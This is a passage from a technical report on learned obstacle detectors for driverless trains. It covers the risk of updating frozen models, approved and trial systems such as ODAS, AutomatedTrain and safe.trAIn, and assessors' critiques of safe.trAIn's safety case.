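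However, an update may make detection worse. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the new release misses an extra 1% of obstacles and that the operator takes two years to notice. The expected number of extra misses is $0.05 \times 0.01 \times 650 \times 2$, or 0.65. Never updating is then safer only if the miss probability would rise by less than about 0.011 percentage points in 35 years. If testing is so poor that half of all updates are bad and the operator needs five years to notice, the threshold is about 0.29 percentage points.

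These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how fast a railway detector becomes outdated. They suggest that the case for never updating depends more on how poorly a replacement can be tested than on how little the railway changes. An operator that has thousands of recorded obstacles and introduces the new model in stages can justify the risk of an update even if the old model becomes outdated slowly, while one that kept no recordings has good reason to fear it.

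The rules make it too easy to keep an old model. An operator who replaces the model has to justify the change and have someone sign for it, but Regulation 402/2013 requires no signature for keeping the old one, because nothing has changed. However, EN 50716 requires a safety analysis of each reported problem, so that analysis should cover the 35 robots that the old model would miss by 2065, alongside the estimated risk of the update.

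## Which learned obstacle detectors have been approved, and on what terms?

No authority has publicly approved a learned detector to do the driver's job on open lines, so the rules for replacing a release are untested there. *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht* (Röhrig, 2025) reports that in September 2025 engineers at the assessment company TÜV Rheinland knew of no obstacle detector that fully takes over this task. DLR, the German Aerospace Center, which also studies railways, wrote in 2026 that full automation of mainline trains still faces regulatory hurdles. Both sources are German, so they are weaker evidence about the trials on open lines in the Czech Republic and France.

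Railways use obstacle detectors that help drivers, and some railways run trains with nobody on board. The table covers the best-documented systems outside closed metros.

| System | Job | Where | Learned? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alstom ODAS | Warns a tram driver, can brake gently | City streets | Not stated | Approved; introduced in 2017 |
| Rail Vision TrackScout | Warns a train driver | Main lines | Yes | On sale; no approval named |
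| Siemens tram, Potsdam | Drives itself, with a safety driver | Streets, up to 50 km/h | Yes, for camera images | Experiment |
| Rio Tinto's trains | Run without staff | Mining railway in Australia | Not stated | In operation |
| AutomatedTrain | Moves empty trains between depot and station | Up to 40 km/h | No learned safety function planned | Demonstrated in September 2026 |
| safe.trAIn | Detects obstacles for a driverless regional train | Research tests, partly simulated | Yes | Assessors found it inadequate |

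### Detectors that help a driver

ODAS, the Obstacle Detection Assistance System, monitors the track ahead of a tram with stereo cameras. Global Railway Review describes it as the world's first homologated (officially approved) obstacle detector for trams. It can be fitted to older trams and to trams from other manufacturers.

It may not involve any learning. Two cameras a distance $B$ apart see the same object at slightly different places in their images, and the shift in pixels is

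$$d = \frac{fB}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the distance to the object and $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With cameras half a metre apart and a focal length of 1,500 pixels, an object 30 m away shifts by 25 pixels. Software can use this to find anything that stands up from the track, without training on pictures of pedestrians. At 300 m the shift is only 2.5 pixels, and an error of half a pixel would put the object anywhere between 250 and 375 m away. The method therefore suits trams much better than fast trains. Since Global Railway Review's description covers neither learning nor updates, ODAS is no evidence that an authority has accepted a frozen network.

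Siemens (2019) describes field tests of a similar assistant, which combines radar, a laser scanner and a camera. The tests had been running in Ulm since 2015. For an experimental tram in Potsdam, Siemens trained the camera software to recognise people, vehicles and signals, and the tram set off by itself when a signal changed to "go". A safety driver remained responsible for the emergency brake, which can injure standing passengers. In a later test on the Berlin S-Bahn, a suburban railway, the detector only recorded data in the background.

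Rail Vision, an Israeli company, sells learned detection. Its claims appear in two paid advertisements. According to *41,5 Millionen Euro für fahrerlose Züge*, its TrackScout product recognises people, animals and vehicles up to 2,000 m ahead and gives the driver more time to react. That range is physically possible with a very narrow telephoto view, but it does not show how often the detector misses a person. *Siemens demonstriert autonome Hinderniserkennung im Zugverkehr* reports that Railserve, an American shunting contractor, has built Rail Vision's technology into a safety platform already on the market. This platform may be the closest thing to a learned detector in commercial railway use, but the advertisements name no assessor, standard or update procedure.

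A warning system is easier to approve than a detector that works alone, because the driver may see what it misses. If a driver overlooks 1% of visible obstacles, the assistant overlooks 20%, and their misses are independent, both overlook only 0.2%, so even a mediocre assistant can help. But if the driver comes to rely on the warnings and overlooks 10%, both overlook 2%, twice the driver's original rate. Approving an assistant therefore requires judging how the driver will behave, and doesn't establish that the detector could work by itself.

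### Trains that run without a driver

Winkler-Höhn, Lauer and colleagues count more than 80 driverless metro lines in 48 cities in *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025). On mainline railways they name only one GoA 4 operation, run by the mining company Rio Tinto. They don't describe how its trains detect obstacles. On a line with very few obstacles, a train could meet its target even with a poor detector.

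The same researchers, from Deutsche Bahn, DLR and other institutes, also tested how a driverless train could notice that it has hit something. In more than 250 staged tests, railway wagons ran over objects such as bones, roof tiles, a bicycle and a shopping trolley. Acceleration sensors on the axle bearings could detect objects that lifted the wheel far enough for it to drop back onto the rail. The sensors worked on smooth, well-maintained main lines, but on worn track they picked up only very large impacts. A missed obstacle is therefore most likely to go unnoticed on quiet branch lines, where a regional operator might most want driverless trains.

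*Hochautomatisierte Zugsteuerung für Bahnstrecken ohne ETCS* (2025) describes the ARTE project, in which Alstom, DLR and the Technical University of Berlin added signal detection, obstacle detection and remote control to existing regional trains. The project was for lines without the European Train Control System (ETCS), which transmits to a train how far it may go and supervises its speed. ARTE was a trial and did not authorise any train to run without a driver.

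### What AutomatedTrain demonstrated

Siemens Mobility, Deutsche Bahn and their partners presented AutomatedTrain in Berlin-Spandau on 8 September 2026 (Railvolution, 2026). Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* describes a converted Mireo regional train that, on command, tests its systems and drives from the depot to its first station, detecting obstacles on the way. The company concludes that fully automated driving is feasible on open railways.

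The demonstration is poor evidence about learned detectors, because the project had planned to avoid them. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2025), a project page from Deutsche Bahn's digitalisation programme, states that the project planned no safety functions based on AI or machine learning. The detector compares its sensor readings with a digital map and reacts to every object on the track the same way, without classifying it. The train sounds its horn or applies the service or emergency brake, depending on how close the object is to the train's path. The partners chose this design to match today's level of safety and to simplify approval. They could have changed the plan in the nine months before the demonstration, but Siemens's announcement mentions sensors, precise positioning and the map, and no learned component.

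This was possible because the trains carried no passengers, ran at up to 40 km/h and avoided level crossings, and ETCS kept other trains out of the way. At 40 km/h, a train that brakes at 1 m/s² after a one-second reaction time stops in about 73 m, compared with almost 690 m at 130 km/h. At 73 m, a lidar still gets dozens of reflections from a standing person, so it can detect the person without a model of what people look like.

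The drawback is that the train also stops for harmless objects, and staff in a control centre must then decide when it may continue. An operator can accept these stops much more easily for an empty train on its way to a depot than for a full one on a main line.

Raphael Pfaff, a professor of rail vehicles in Aachen, made the same choice in SAMU, another project on driverless stabling. According to System Bahn, he did so because learned perception either makes too many errors or can't be shown to reach the required safety level. Siemens itself, however, assumes in its safe.trAIn slides from April 2025 that only machine learning can detect obstacles in an open environment. Both positions can be right if regional trains at full speed need machine learning but slow, empty trains don't.

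AutomatedTrain used no learned component, and it still did not end in an approval. Its engineers had expected that the new function would not become part of a vehicle authorisation during the project. The run therefore does not show how an authority would treat a frozen network or the simpler design without one.

### The 22 concerns

safe.trAIn is the fullest test so far of whether engineers can justify a learned detector. Sixteen partners led by Siemens worked on it from January 2022 to March 2025. Its method, which *Landscape of AI safety concerns* sets out, starts from a list of known weaknesses of AI systems. The developer picks those relevant to the train and breaks each one down into concrete goals. Each goal then gets a requirement that someone can check, and the developer gathers measurements to show that the detector meets it.

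One concern on the list is lack of robustness. For a regional train, this includes poor detection in fog and heavy rain, which matter much less to a vehicle inside a factory. The requirement might be a minimum detection rate in fog, with test results from foggy scenes as evidence.

The table groups the 22 concerns by the evidence that Zeller and Schnitzer propose.

| Concern | Evidence |
|---|---|
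| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain | A documented process for defining and maintaining it |
| Poorly planned performance requirements; insufficient development documents; untrustworthy data sources; missing understanding of the data; poor model design | Reviews and documentation |
| Too little transparency for stakeholders | Records of the data and development; a user manual |
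| Hardware problems | Tests on the real computer, including its speed |
| Biased data; inaccurate labels; unrepresentative data; badly split data | Measures of data quality, some judged by experts |
| Over- and underfitting; lack of explainability; lack of robustness | Training curves and tests of performance, explanations and robustness |
| Integration problems | Established practice for safety-critical software |
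| Problems with operational data | Trials on test tracks or in shadow mode |
| Gap between synthetic and real data | A theoretical argument; **not demonstrated** |
| Unreliability in corner cases | **Not demonstrated** |
| Uncertainty | **Not addressed** |
| Data drift | Known methods, **not applied** |
| Concept drift | Set aside as irrelevant |

Seventeen concerns therefore have a proposed method. This does not show that the detector passed, because a method only helps if someone also sets a threshold and the detector reaches it.

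The explanation tests show how hard this can be. In one, engineers gave a network example images of a concept, such as a person on the rails, and measured how strongly the concept influenced the answer "obstacle". The project's slides report identical scores for "human on rail" and "vehicle on rail", and interpret this to mean that the network responds to something the two have in common. That could be the blocked rails, as the engineers want, or an irrelevant feature of the images. The slides list the lack of guidance on interpreting scores and setting thresholds as a drawback of the method.

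The concern about uncertainty is that an image may come from outside the conditions the detector was built for, be too noisy to interpret, or show something the model has learned too little about. If a detector could reliably report any of these problems, the train could slow down before the detector missed an obstacle.

Zeller and Schnitzer call for a reliable monitor in service to address corner cases, uncertainty and data drift, three of the four unresolved concerns. The project was much better at producing evidence before a train enters service than at planning how to gather it afterwards. This is a serious weakness for any frozen model, and it is worst for one that is never updated, because that model depends on monitoring for the whole life of the train.

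### What the assessors found

TÜV Rheinland and TÜV NORD, another assessment company, each examined the example safety case and reached a negative verdict. Both had little reason to be harsh, since they were partners in the project and received money from the same ministry. Röhrig and Walter conclude that the detector's poor performance in tests rules out its intended use. TÜV NORD's *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn* adds that the detector did not reach the required range of 600 m, roughly the braking distance of a train at 125 km/h.

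Better detection alone would not have been enough, because the safety argument also had gaps. Röhrig was not convinced by the choice of pass marks or by the size and representativeness of the tests. Engineers had used heat maps to show which pixels led to a network's answer, but the maps' meaning depended heavily on who was looking at them. These criticisms apply even to concerns the project had methods for, such as explainability and unrepresentative data. Missing test data had delayed the whole project and the assessors could only start late, so limited data and resources may explain some of the gaps.

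The partners also did not check their tools. CENELEC's strictest tool class, T3, covers tools whose output ends up in the running software, and many machine-learning tools belong in it. If a labelling program shifts every box by a few pixels, the network learns the shifted positions, and nobody will find the error by reading the weights. TÜV NORD considers tools much more important in machine learning than in ordinary development because the training process, not a programmer, produces the function.

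The redundancy did not convince the assessors either. The slides show separate paths through cameras and lidar, with learned and conventional detectors. Röhrig reports that the project considered such dissimilar paths but did not implement them, and that it remained unclear whether the components performed better combined than individually.

Röhrig also rejects relaxing the target for safeguards that operators check periodically, which ATO-RISK, the earlier project on acceptable risk, allows. Periodic checks find parts that have broken since the last check. A network's errors are mostly there from the start, so repeating the same test on the same weights every year would reveal nothing new.

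### Section 2½

The railway standard EN 50129 requires a technical safety report, whose second section shows that the system works correctly. The usual methods are preventing design errors and proving that the function is correct. Röhrig considers these insufficient for learned components, because developers can find many errors in such components only by testing. TÜV Rheinland therefore describes an additional "Section 2½" for the remaining uncertainties. It covers, in particular, dangerous errors that testers found but developers could not correct without unwanted side effects.

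Suppose tests show that a detector misses cable drums, and every attempt to retrain it makes it worse at detecting people. Section 2½ would record the cable drums as a known failure, and the assessor would have to decide whether the train is safe enough anyway. If the model is never updated, the list of known failures can only grow as the operator discovers more.

This also changes what an assessor does. Assessors of conventional software mostly check whether the developer followed the rules, but both TÜV companies expect assessors of a learned detector to rely more on expert judgement about the specific case. Two competent assessors could then disagree about the same detector, and an approval for one train would be of limited help to the next applicant. Röhrig doesn't think the project's approach can yet become a general standard, and believes EN 50716 has strengthened the industry's reservations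 about machine learning.

Still, neither company rejected the method. Röhrig calls it promising if developers carry it out more fully and precisely, and TÜV NORD considers it suitable in principle. DIN's final report on the same project is much more optimistic, claiming that safe.trAIn created the prerequisites for deploying driverless regional trains. Given the test results, that claim holds at most for the terminology and procedures.

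The next German project, RemODtrAIn, builds on safe.trAIn and AutomatedTrain but gives learned detection a smaller role. A person will remotely control an ICE 4 high-speed train within a depot, with AI-supported obstacle detection as an aid. Siemens' *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection for Train Operations* reports that the partners plan to test the detector on the Berlin S-Bahn in daily service and have scheduled the vehicle tests for 2028.
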